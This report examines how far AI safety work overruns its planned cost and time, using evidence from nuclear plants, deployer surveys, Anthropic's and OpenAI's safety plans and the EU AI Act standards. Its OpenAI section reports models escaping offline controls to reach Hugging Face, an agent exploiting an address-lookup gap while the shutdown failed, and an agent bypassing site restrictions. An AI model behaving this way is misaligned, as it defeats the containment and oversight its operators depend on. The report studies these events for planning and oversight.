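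Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, tried to separate the causes of rising construction costs. They split the cost of a standard plant into 61 accounts and found that 72% of the growth from 1976 to 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. They then studied the airtight containment building around the reactor from 1976 to 2017. They modelled its cost from the quantities of steel and concrete, their prices and the speed at which crews installed them, and assigned each change to a likely cause. About 30% of the increase came from inspectors and safety paperwork slowing down the work, and roughly another 30% from research and redesign. That leaves about 40% from construction sites becoming less efficient, including crews waiting for tools and materials.

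That 30% is a minimum for safety's share, because some of the redesign was also for safety. For example, the newer building can cool itself without an operator, but it needs a steel shell five times as thick. The figure covers only the containment building, whose direct cost was 3% to 4% of the plant's total in 1976 and 1987. Eash-Gates and colleagues chose that building partly because safety matters so much there. At most, this shows that safety rules were a substantial cause of the cost growth and probably not the only large one.

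They also found that plants became more expensive as more were built. Industry guidelines assume that costs fall by around 6% each time total capacity doubles. In the United States, costs more than doubled instead, and for three of the four standard designs, the first plant built was the cheapest. Forecasters had assumed that each plant would repeat the last one, but the rules and sites kept changing.

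### What carries over to AI agents

Requirements that emerge during the work will probably cause as much trouble for agents as they did for reactors. According to the Energy Information Administration, when rules are changing, a slow project is more likely to meet a new rule, which forces the builders to redo finished work and delays the project further. Agent teams face the same problem, since a retailer whose tests take four months is more likely to see its model replaced before they finish than one whose tests take four weeks.

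Rare failures carry over too, along with the arithmetic for ruling them out. To be 95% confident that its agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than one refund in 10,000, the retailer needs about 30,000 refunds without one. At 1,000 refunds a month that is two and a half years. But the retailer can do something that a carmaker can't, which is to make the mistake cheap. With a hard cap of $200 per refund, it might accept one bad refund in 500, and 1,500 clean ones would be enough. (This works only for harms that the cap really limits, and a leak of customer data is not one of them.)

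Nuclear construction has physical problems that AI agents don't. Crews at two recent American plants placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assume. A developer that fixes a safeguard can also copy the fix to every customer almost for free, while each reactor needed its own concrete. The cost ratios of 2.1 to 3.8 are therefore a poor guide to an agent's budget. The time ratios may be slightly better, since some of the causes, such as redesign and repeated checking, also apply to agents.

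Aviation's modest percentages are also a poor guide for agents, because a company working to level A knows from the start which 71 objectives it has to meet and can hire people who have met them before. Agents have no such settled list, so a team has to work out what "safe enough" requires while it is paying for the work. If a list emerges, an extra 25% or so might become a fair estimate for a team that knows the rules.

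Projects of a kind the planners had not done before often took about twice as long as planned. The Windows push took about 2 times as long, the groups of nuclear plants 1.5 to 2.2 times, and the first services from Google and Cruise 1.6 and 2.2 times. These overruns are noticeably worse than that of the typical IT project, which finishes near its approved budget, though comparing time with cost is only a rough guide. These cases are also well known partly because they went badly, and safety work that finished on schedule attracts less attention, so a factor of 2 could be too pessimistic for a small agent with few permissions.

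Leaving out projects that never finished biases overrun ratios in the other direction. Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022, and it has no overrun ratio because it never launched a driverless service for the public. Utilities abandoned two reactors at the VC Summer site in South Carolina in 2017, after spending $9 billion. The study of 75 plants leaves out every plant due after 1986, and American utilities cancelled more than 100 other reactor orders, many because demand for electricity had grown less than expected. Developers seldom announce that they gave up because a product was too hard to make safe, so nobody knows how many projects were abandoned for that reason. The retailer can use a ratio from finished projects to estimate how late its refund agent may be, but it needs a separate estimate of the chance that the agent never becomes safe enough to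 launch.

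## What do companies that deploy AI agents report?

Companies that run agents report that the need to check the agents' work limits how far they can deploy them, and most say they have overspent on AI. Hardly any have published both an estimate of their safety work and what it actually took, so nobody can calculate an overrun ratio from these reports. The reports are more useful for finding work that a plan is likely to leave out. The best evidence comes from researchers who interviewed the engineers involved. The surveys are larger, but most of their sponsors sell a remedy for the problem being measured.

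### What engineers told researchers

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the 86 survey responses about agents already in use or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so some percentages are based on only about 30 answers.

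Most of these agents do very little before a person intervenes. Of 60 systems, 68% run for at most ten steps and 47% for fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had fixed the agent's sequence of tasks in advance. Some gave the agent read-only access or launched it inside the company first, where mistakes do less harm. Safety restrictions like these cost little to set up, but they make the agent less useful, and a safety budget is unlikely to include that loss.

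People also do most of the testing. Among 31 respondents, 74% relied on human checks of the agent's output, and 52% used another model as a judge, usually alongside people. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no standard set of test tasks with known answers. Two teams needed months to collect and label the data for one. Some mistakes still show up late. One team, whose agent helps clinicians get insurance approval, learns about errors only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

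When Pan and colleagues asked about the biggest challenge, 38% of 29 respondents chose technical performance, which includes reliability. Another 17% chose compliance, and 3%, or one person, chose governance. The compliance and governance figures leave out some safety work because it falls under technical performance. For example, an agent that pays a refund twice is both unreliable and unsafe. In interviews, the teams said they currently prioritize quality over security and rely on restrictions to keep the agent secure, although 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. Some teams may not have reached the expensive part of the safety work yet.

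Pan and colleagues studied only agents that had reached a pilot or full use. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) gives a better view of agents that did not get that far. It draws on interviews with 16 people at 12 companies about the use of AI in software development. Four of the companies were experimenting with more capable systems than those they used every day. One of these, in a safety-regulated industry, had built a group of agents that worked through possible malfunctions, rated the severity of each and drew up a table of requirements. Using it for safety-related work required documented limits on the tool's behaviour, which the company could not provide because the system's output varies from run to run. Even an accurate forecast of the engineering hours could therefore have been wrong about the launch.

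Human review was the check these companies trusted, but it was also the bottleneck. One safety-regulated company requires two people to evaluate code. Two participants said that for complex or unusual tasks, writing the code themselves was faster than checking the agent's version line by line. But checking doesn't always cancel out the benefit of using agents. At another company, code-review agents reportedly cut the time needed to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours.

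Reviewing finished work is also only part of the oversight. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits before a run, planned the task with the agent and watched it work. A budget that covers only the final review omits these three activities. The developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, so they probably spend fewer hours than thorough checking would take. Twelve of the 17 work for Microsoft, as do the researchers, so the results may strongly reflect one company's habits.

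Bain's *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why* reports similar results from a larger survey, of 951 respondents in 2026. Only 7% of companies ran fully autonomous agents in production. Another 38% mostly required human approval, and 32% used guardrails with a person handling the exceptions. Bain, a consultancy, advises companies on automation, but it has no obvious reason to understate agents' autonomy.

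### Missed budgets

Several surveys from 2026 asked companies how well they had budgeted for AI. Only one, sponsored by the software company SnapLogic, asked specifically about agents. Bacudo (2026) reports on it in *Most firms ditch agentic AI projects over unclear value*. CFO Dive covers a survey by Mavvrik, and CIO Dive describes its sample. The other two surveys are in McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget* and IDC (2026).

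| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapLogic | Software that connects agents to business systems | 1,000 IT decision-makers in the UK, US and Germany | 89% had overspent on agents, 64% moderately or significantly |
| Mavvrik | AI cost management | 396 organizations | 11% could forecast AI spending to within 10% |
| McKinsey | Consulting, including on AI costs | Organizations at various stages of using AI | 93% had exceeded their AI budgets |
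| IDC | Market research and advice | Organizations in the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa | 61% had exceeded their 2025 cloud AI budget |

If companies set their budgets at an unbiased P50, about half would exceed them. All three surveys that asked about overspending found that more than half did, so AI budgets are probably too low generally. For comparison, 40% of the IT projects in Flyvbjerg's 2022 data went over budget. The surveys' figures range from 61% to 93%, which suggests that the exact share depends a lot on whom the sponsor asks and how. SnapLogic's 89% also includes companies that overspent only slightly.

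Less information is available about the size of the misses. CFO Dive reported that in Mavvrik's 2025 survey, 56% of companies missed their AI cost forecasts by 11% to 25%, and 24% missed by more than 50%. The 24% is not far from the 18% of IT projects that overran by more than half. But 15% of companies forecast to within 10% that year, which leaves only about 5% that missed by 26% to 50%. It would be odd for so few companies to fall in that middle range, so the 24% may not be reliable.

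A bigger problem is that these surveys measure total AI spending, and none of them separates out safety. In Mavvrik's 2026 survey, 43% of companies named token costs (what providers charge for the pieces of text a model processes) as a top source of unexpected spending. Some of that money goes to safeguards, but nobody has reported how much. A company whose red-teaming took three times as long as planned might report no AI overspending if the testers' salaries came out of the security department's budget.

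In the SnapLogic survey, only 42% of respondents said they could accurately forecast future AI spending, but 81% said they could accurately measure what each agent costs. The second figure is encouraging because reference class forecasting needs both actual costs and original estimates. Those companies already have the actual costs, and keeping the original estimates takes almost no effort.

Answers about governance vary even more than answers about budgets. In the same survey, 93% said they had a policy for AI agents covering all or most of the business, yet 36% said that AI investment was moving faster than their ability to govern agents and put them to work. *The Six Challenges of Agentic AI and How to Overcome Them* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) repeats a second-hand figure that 13% of companies believe their governance of agents is adequate, though this may cover different companies. The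 93% and 13% figures could both be true, because writing a policy is much easier than enforcing it. A planner who treats governance as finished once the policy exists will probably underestimate the remaining work.

### Gartner's forecast of cancellations

In June 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. This figure is a forecast, though other writers often quote it as if Gartner had counted cancellations. The announcement also mentions a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll was about how much their organizations had invested, not cancellations.

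More than half of the forecast period has now passed, and there is still no public count of how many agent projects companies have started and how many they have cancelled. The closest figure is from SnapLogic's survey, in which 54% of companies had abandoned agent projects because the value was unclear. That is a share of companies, and the share of projects could be much lower. If every company runs *n* projects and each project has the same independent chance *p* of being abandoned, the share of companies that have abandoned at least one is

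1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For this to equal 54%, *p* must be 32% if companies run two projects each, 14% if they run five and 7% if they run ten. The real share of projects could be higher, since failures may cluster in badly run companies and the question covered only one reason for stopping. SnapLogic's result is therefore compatible with Gartner's forecast but gives it little support.

In a survey of 782 managers of IT infrastructure and operations in November and December 2025, Gartner (2026) found that 28% of AI use cases fully succeeded and 20% failed outright. About half fell in between, and if companies eventually drop enough of those, the total share that failed or was dropped could pass 40%. But the survey covered all kinds of AI in one type of department, and took place only about five months after the prediction.

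Mavvrik's survey gives a rough idea of how often cost leads organizations to delay or cancel AI initiatives. According to CFO Dive, 62% of organizations had a surprise AI cost that changed a business decision, and a quarter of those delayed or cancelled an AI initiative, which would be about 16% of all the organizations. CIO Dive describes the same result as a quarter of all respondents. The result combines delays with cancellations and doesn't isolate safety costs.

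Even at the end of 2027 it may be hard to tell whether Gartner was right, because the share of cancelled projects will depend on whether the count includes chatbots and older automation relabelled as agents. Gartner complained about this relabelling in the same announcement, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors were genuine. Many of the cancelled projects will have been safe enough to launch but not worth the money, so 40% is not the chance that the retailer's refund agent never becomes safe enough.

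### Why plans for agents go wrong

Soundaramourty and colleagues give the fullest explanation of why estimates for AI projects fail. They present no measurements to support it, but several of the problems they describe match what engineers told the interviewers.

One problem is that teams have to tune the guardrails repeatedly. Suppose the retailer's agent refunds a jacket the customer has clearly worn. The team tightens the instructions, and the agent starts refusing refunds for jackets that arrived damaged. The team loosens them, and the agent refunds some worn jackets again. After each change the team has to repeat the earlier tests, because fixing one error can bring back another. Soundaramourty and colleagues think this tuning can determine the whole schedule. Pan and colleagues found signs of the same process in agents' standing instructions, which tend to grow as teams add guardrails,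 exceptions and policies. In 12% of the systems, or about four out of 33, the instructions were longer than 10,000 tokens, roughly 7,500 English words.

The parts of an agent system are also tightly coupled. A change in the format of the order data, for example, can make the agent's instructions wrong. When several agents work together, Soundaramourty and colleagues count one interaction test for each direction between each pair, or *N*(*N* − 1) tests for *N* agents. Two agents need 2 tests and ten need 90, which is 45 times as many, so a planner who assumes that five times the agents need five times the testing would plan for far too little. This is a worst case, because a well-designed system doesn't let every agent talk to every other one.

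The definition of "done" can also change. In one example, the team reaches its accuracy target and then the legal department rejects the remaining rate of false statements. Even when the definition is fixed, a team may be unable to meet it. The safety-regulated company with the malfunction agents knew what it had to document but could not do so.

Soundaramourty and colleagues illustrate this with an invented project to build a support assistant. The first estimate is 6 to 8 weeks, and a series of checks raises it to 12 to 16. The check on safety and reliability adds 3 to 5 weeks. However, the additions from all the checks total 11 to 14 weeks, which would bring the estimate to 17 to 22 weeks unless some of the work overlaps. The example is a useful list of tasks that planners forget, but the doubling is not evidence because the project is invented. Soundaramourty and colleagues suggest that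 future researchers collect estimates and actual results from AI projects.

Model updates add another round of work. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had to keep an old model running beside the new one because its instructions and tests depended on how the old model behaved. Others avoided training models on their own data, partly because they would have to pay for the training again with each new version. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues describe a company that needs earlier versions to stay available so that it can reproduce past results. If an outside vendor supplies the model, the company's contract needs to cover this. Update work is easy to forget because the deployer doesn't choose when it arrives. If the retailer has 1,000 test conversations and a person needs three minutes to mark each one, every new model requires 50 hours of marking, not counting any fixes. A plan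 that allows for one update a year will be 100 hours short if there are three.

### How much human review costs

Some analysts expect human checking to be the largest cost of long agent tasks. Suppose an agent uses $15 of computing to attempt a task that would take a specialist an hour, and a specialist who costs $100 an hour spends 12 minutes checking the result, which adds $20. If half of the attempts fail, the company pays for two attempts and two checks on average, or $70 for each success. Halving the price of computing would save only $15 of the $70. Human checking makes up a smaller share of the cost where software can do much of the checking, as in programming, where automatic tests catch many mistakes.

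In surveys, companies name tokens as a leading source of surprise costs, but their AI bills may not include reviewers' salaries. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed considered running costs negligible compared with the expert labour they would otherwise have paid for.

For agents that take many small actions, the number of reviews matters most. Daily review hours equal the number of actions per day, times the share that a person reviews, times the minutes per review, divided by 60. At 10,000 actions a day, reviewing 5% of them for three minutes each means 500 reviews and 25 hours of work. If the share turns out to be 10%, the work takes 50 hours.

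| Share of actions reviewed | 1 minute each | 3 minutes each | 6 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| 5% | 8 hours | 25 hours | 50 hours |
| 10% | 17 hours | 50 hours | 100 hours |

Errors in the rate and the time per case multiply. A planner who expects 5% and three minutes, but gets 10% and six minutes, needs four times the planned staff. At $40 an hour, that raises the annual cost from $365,000 (25 hours a day) to almost $1.5 million (100 hours a day). The company pays this every year, so a wrong guess can easily cost more than an overrun in the testing before launch.

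Even an intervention rate of 10% may be an underestimate for many current agents. Most of the systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed run for at most ten steps before a person steps in, which means at least one intervention for every ten steps. Those that run for fewer than five steps have at least one for every four. In many of these systems, however, the person who steps in is an employee using the agent for their own work, so the company may not need to hire anyone.

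Companies can save money by reviewing faster, but hurried reviewers catch less. If four reviewers split 25 hours of work a day, each would handle about 125 requests. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers had already become much less careful after fifty. More testing before launch could reduce the need for review, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that most deployers can't afford to test multi-step agents thoroughly and so need people to supervise the agents while they run. If so, a company that cuts its testing budget may save nothing, because it spends the money on review instead.

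A pilot can narrow the range before the company commits to a budget. If 50 of the first 1,000 actions need human review, the true share is probably between 3.7% and 6.4%, assuming those actions are typical of later ones. At 10,000 actions a day and three minutes per review, the company should plan for 18 to 32 hours of review a day.

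## Have AI developers and standards bodies kept to their own safety plans?

Companies that deploy agents rarely publish their estimates, but AI developers and regulators sometimes announce safety goals with target dates. They have met most of the small, near-term goals within days of the target date, but have postponed, replaced or dropped several of the large ones, some before the date arrived. Hardly any of these plans had a public budget, so this section mostly compares planned and actual timing.

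| Plan | Planned date or budget | Position in early December 2026 | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023: solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2027, with 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 | No ratio, because the team lasted 10 of the 48 months |
| Anthropic, September 2023: have stricter safeguards ready before models become more dangerous, or pause | No date, because the trigger was what a model could do | Safeguards for the next level in force since May 2025; pause commitment dropped in February 2026 | No ratio |
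| Anthropic, April 2025: detect most model problems through interpretability | 2027 | Tools in use but not reliable enough to be the main defence | Not yet due |
| Anthropic, February 2026: Frontier Safety Roadmap | Seven goals that Anthropic has now graded | Six completed, at least broadly, and one retired | 0.7 to 4.2 times the planned time |
| OpenAI, 2026: release GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | About a month, if the later model counts |
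| EU, May 2023: technical standards for high-risk AI | 30 April 2025 | Target moved to the last quarter of 2026 | 1.7 to 1.9 times, on the new target |
| EU, 2024: apply the rules for high-risk AI | August 2026 and August 2027 | Moved to December 2027 and August 2028 | 16 and 12 months |

### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems, but acknowledged that success was not guaranteed. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

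Leike wrote when he left that the team had struggled to get computing power. The journalist Jeremy Kahn then reported, citing half a dozen people, that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests. The promise also covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI grew. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team was due an average of five a year, which would be 0.5% of the total if OpenAI later grew to 1,000 units.

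Measured only by cost, Superalignment finished under budget, because OpenAI spent less on it than it had promised. Cancelled IT projects can look cheap for the same reason. The four-year estimate never got a fair test either, because it assumed resources that the team apparently didn't receive. The goal still looks distant. In November 2026, eight months before the original date, OpenAI held that it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

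### Anthropic's interpretability goal

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an April 2025 essay that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand models completely to favouring work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were working better, and Anthropic already uses them in monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

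Amodei's 2027 goal looks behind schedule, but it has not failed yet. The team gave up a different aim, which had no date. Amodei's goal was to detect problems, which may not require a complete understanding, and the team's new priorities are closer to that goal than the old ones were. The team also changed its priorities partly in response to new information. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read the written reasoning may therefore catch less, which makes tools for examining the model's internals more urgent.

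### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, Anthropic mainly promised to have stricter safeguards in place if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons. If it could not get the safeguards ready in time, it would pause training or hold back the model. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for more capable ones.

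A promise like this doesn't depend on a good forecast. If the safeguards take twice as long as expected, the developer delays the model and bears the consequences of its own bad estimate. But a developer under pressure can also save time by changing the requirements.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They included its weapons classifiers and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic (2026) describes the costs to the company as reasonable. However, EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* lists an amendment of 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation, that narrowed the kinds of insider threat ASL-3 security had to cover. Anthropic therefore largely met its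 2023 promise, though against a somewhat easier security requirement.

The higher levels were a bigger problem. Anthropic had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details as it learned more about the risks. Instead, in February 2026 it released version 3.0 of the policy, which replaced many of the old commitments. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change.

The tests had been less clear than expected. Models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't easily argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

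Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they moved slowly. Finally, some of the safeguards it had in mind for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organization RAND has described a security standard that would stop the most capable state attackers, and judged it "currently not possible".

Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations if other companies don't. It must also publish regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated, non-binding goals on which it publicly grades its progress. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic dropped its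 commitment to pause but did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Holden Karnofsky, who led work on Anthropic's new policy, had been pushing for the change for about a year. Karnofsky thinks some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work and that the new policy will reduce risk more, especially if other developers copy it. Karnofsky also denied that Anthropic was reacting to a sudden rise in danger or had only just realized that strong regulation was unlikely. The argument about distortion is plausible, because a requirement written in 2023 can keep engineers working on a safeguard that matters less in 2026. A retailer, for example, might keep testing its refund agent against an attack that no longer works.

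Critics reply that a promise gives outsiders little protection if the company can rewrite it when it becomes difficult to keep. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had "almost no meaningful commitments" left about releasing models. The company promises to make a good argument that a release is safe, but it also decides what counts as a good argument. The dispute continued into October. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the new policy among his complaints about the company. Amodei answered that the change was necessary for flexibility and pointed to safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as its strict biological safeguards and the delay of its Mythos model.

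Karnofsky may be right that the new policy directs effort better, but the critics are right that it removes the automatic delay the old policy called for when safeguards took longer than estimated. Someone at Anthropic now has to decide to delay the model, at a time when delay is expensive.

Most of the failed forecasts here were about something other than hours of work. Anthropic had expected clearer tests and more help from governments than it got. A safety plan can depend on assumptions like these without listing them, and adding a percentage to the staff budget won't make up for it if they are wrong.

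### Grading the Roadmap

The Roadmap is the closest thing to a public dataset of planned and actual times for AI safety work. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records the original wording and target date of each goal the company has finished or substantially changed, and explains what happened. By October 2026 it included seven goals with a result. The ratios below come from its dates, which are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

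| Goal | Date set | Target | Result | Actual ÷ planned time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated red-teaming at least as good as outside participants in a bug bounty | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Done 6 October | 0.72 |
| Internal report on data retention | 19 February | 1 April | Done 29 March | 0.93 |
| Prototype that checks which model produced an output | 2 April | 30 September | Done 30 September | 1.00 |
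| Choose and start long-range security projects | 19 February | 1 April | Done by 2 April | 1.02 at most |
| Policy proposals for governments | 19 February | 1 July | Done by 8 July | 1.05 at most |
| First phase of a trial of extreme security | 2 April | 15 May | Broadly done 30 September | 4.2 |
| Systematic checks that Claude follows its constitution | 19 February | 1 October | Retired 19 October, partly done | None |

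The median of the six ratios is about 1.0, and the security trial raises the mean to about 1.5. IT projects have the same pattern, but six goals at one company are far too few to show that it holds for safety work.

The security trial also shows how much delay a revised deadline can hide. Anthropic planned to list the components needed for extremely secure working, and to estimate their cost and timing, by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September because it wanted the same people to work on more pressing security improvements. The trial finished exactly on time under the revised plan, but it took more than four times as long as originally planned. Anthropic also left out most of the work on physical security.

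That trial included an error in the other direction. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. A company that had budgeted on the May view would have ruled out a safeguard that was apparently feasible.

The red-teaming goal went best. Anthropic had called it a research problem where progress was unpredictable, and had only moderate confidence in meeting the target. It then built a system that searches for ways past the classifiers guarding against biological weapons, and compared the system with people competing for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. This is some evidence that AI can shorten safety work, at least where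 a program can generate many attacks and check which ones succeed.

The retired goal is harder to grade. Anthropic kept Claude's constitution, its published account of how the model should behave, up to date and used interpretability in its assessments. It also sampled its training data for conflicts with the constitution, then stopped doing so routinely because existing reviews were already catching the same problems, which seems a sensible reason. But it acknowledged that it had challenged its own arguments for Claude's alignment less thoroughly than it intended. Anthropic had been only moderately confident about the interpretability work, which it delivered, and highly confident about most of the rest of the assessments, apparently including the part that fell short.

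These results probably make Anthropic look more punctual than it is. The red-teaming goal, due in January 2027, is in the table only because Anthropic finished it early, and the other goals due that month have no grade yet. Of the six goals due by October, one slipped by months and another ended unfinished. The hardest goal may also have the latest deadline. Anthropic (2026) has until July 2027 to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements, and in October it added two areas of work to that goal.

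Anthropic also grades itself, and some goals leave a lot of room for interpretation. It is easy to check whether Anthropic met a goal like "write a report", but deciding whether a goal was "broadly achieved" takes judgment. However, Anthropic publishes a log of every change, including a July correction to a deadline it had mistyped as 15 September. Nobody could have calculated the ratio of 4.2 without the old versions. If other developers kept similar logs, planners could start to build a reference class from them.

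### OpenAI's delays in 2026

Much of the safety work that slowed OpenAI in 2026 appeared in no public plan. In early July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI began treating this as a security incident on 5 July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that could run code or reach the internet, then examining each type of work separately before letting it resume.

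On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a further delay. OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's scaling policy. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI slowed down because the framework required stronger safeguards before development could continue at full speed.

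On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that OpenAI gave no date for restarting that run and now considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack by themselves. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total.

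The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level. It said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it judged the new safeguards sufficient. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra within days, Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September.

The improved controls failed less than two weeks later. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to be offline, exploited a gap in how internet address lookups were filtered and sent a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the agent ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped training and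 evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved, which meant discarding finished work.

During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* described this as a delay, while Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) described it as a cancellation. If GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, is the same project under a new number, the release slipped by about a month. If it is a different model, GPT-6.1 counts as an abandoned project and has no overrun ratio.

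On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

OpenAI had not published a schedule for Astra's safety work, so outsiders cannot calculate how far it overran. Even the "two weeks" given for the first pause was reported only afterwards. Work that fell under both pauses lost about 25 of the 88 days from 5 July to 1 October. A team that had planned 63 days of such work would therefore have needed about 88, or about 1.4 times as long, even if it had estimated the work itself correctly. Some work waited longer because OpenAI kept it on hold until engineers had moved it to more secure systems.

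Reviewing older activity added still more work, as OpenAI now looks for past incidents instead of waiting for staff to report them. In one incident, which came to light in September, an agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics site in June. A plan for the summer's safety work would have needed to include time to investigate what agents had done in the spring.

### Europe's missing standards

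The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The law states these requirements in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. The retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that sorted the retailer's job applications would.

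In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by 30 April 2025. They missed that date, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to speed up the work, including skipping a final vote on some drafts. They aimed to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. The work would then take 40 to 43 months instead of the planned 23.

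A forecaster taking the outside view would have predicted much of this delay. European standards commonly take about three years, because committees of experts, many of them volunteers, must reach consensus and then answer comments from national bodies. Three years from May 2023 would have been May 2026. The committee also began before lawmakers had agreed on the Act's text, so it had to write detailed rules for requirements that were still changing.

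The late standards then helped delay the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because companies had no standards to follow and partly as one of several measures to ease regulation. The EU moved the main start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

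The delay gives a company deploying a high-risk agent more time, but the company has to estimate the cost of meeting requirements whose details it doesn't yet know. A company that prepared early for August 2026 may have to redo some of the work when the final standards appear.

### Bad estimates, new information and changed goals

The European standards are the clearest case of a bad estimate. The task stayed roughly the same, and the time allowed was shorter than such tasks usually take. Adding time to the schedule based on how long past standards took would have helped.

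OpenAI's delays came mostly from new information. Nobody could have predicted the particular gap in the address filtering or GPT-6.1's poor test results, but a planner can expect some tests to fail and some controls to leak. An organization that excuses every delay caused by a surprise, as the thesis students did, will keep making plans that leave no time for surprises. Delays like OpenAI's therefore belong in the record of past overruns used for budgeting, even though they are weak evidence of how well the engineers estimated.

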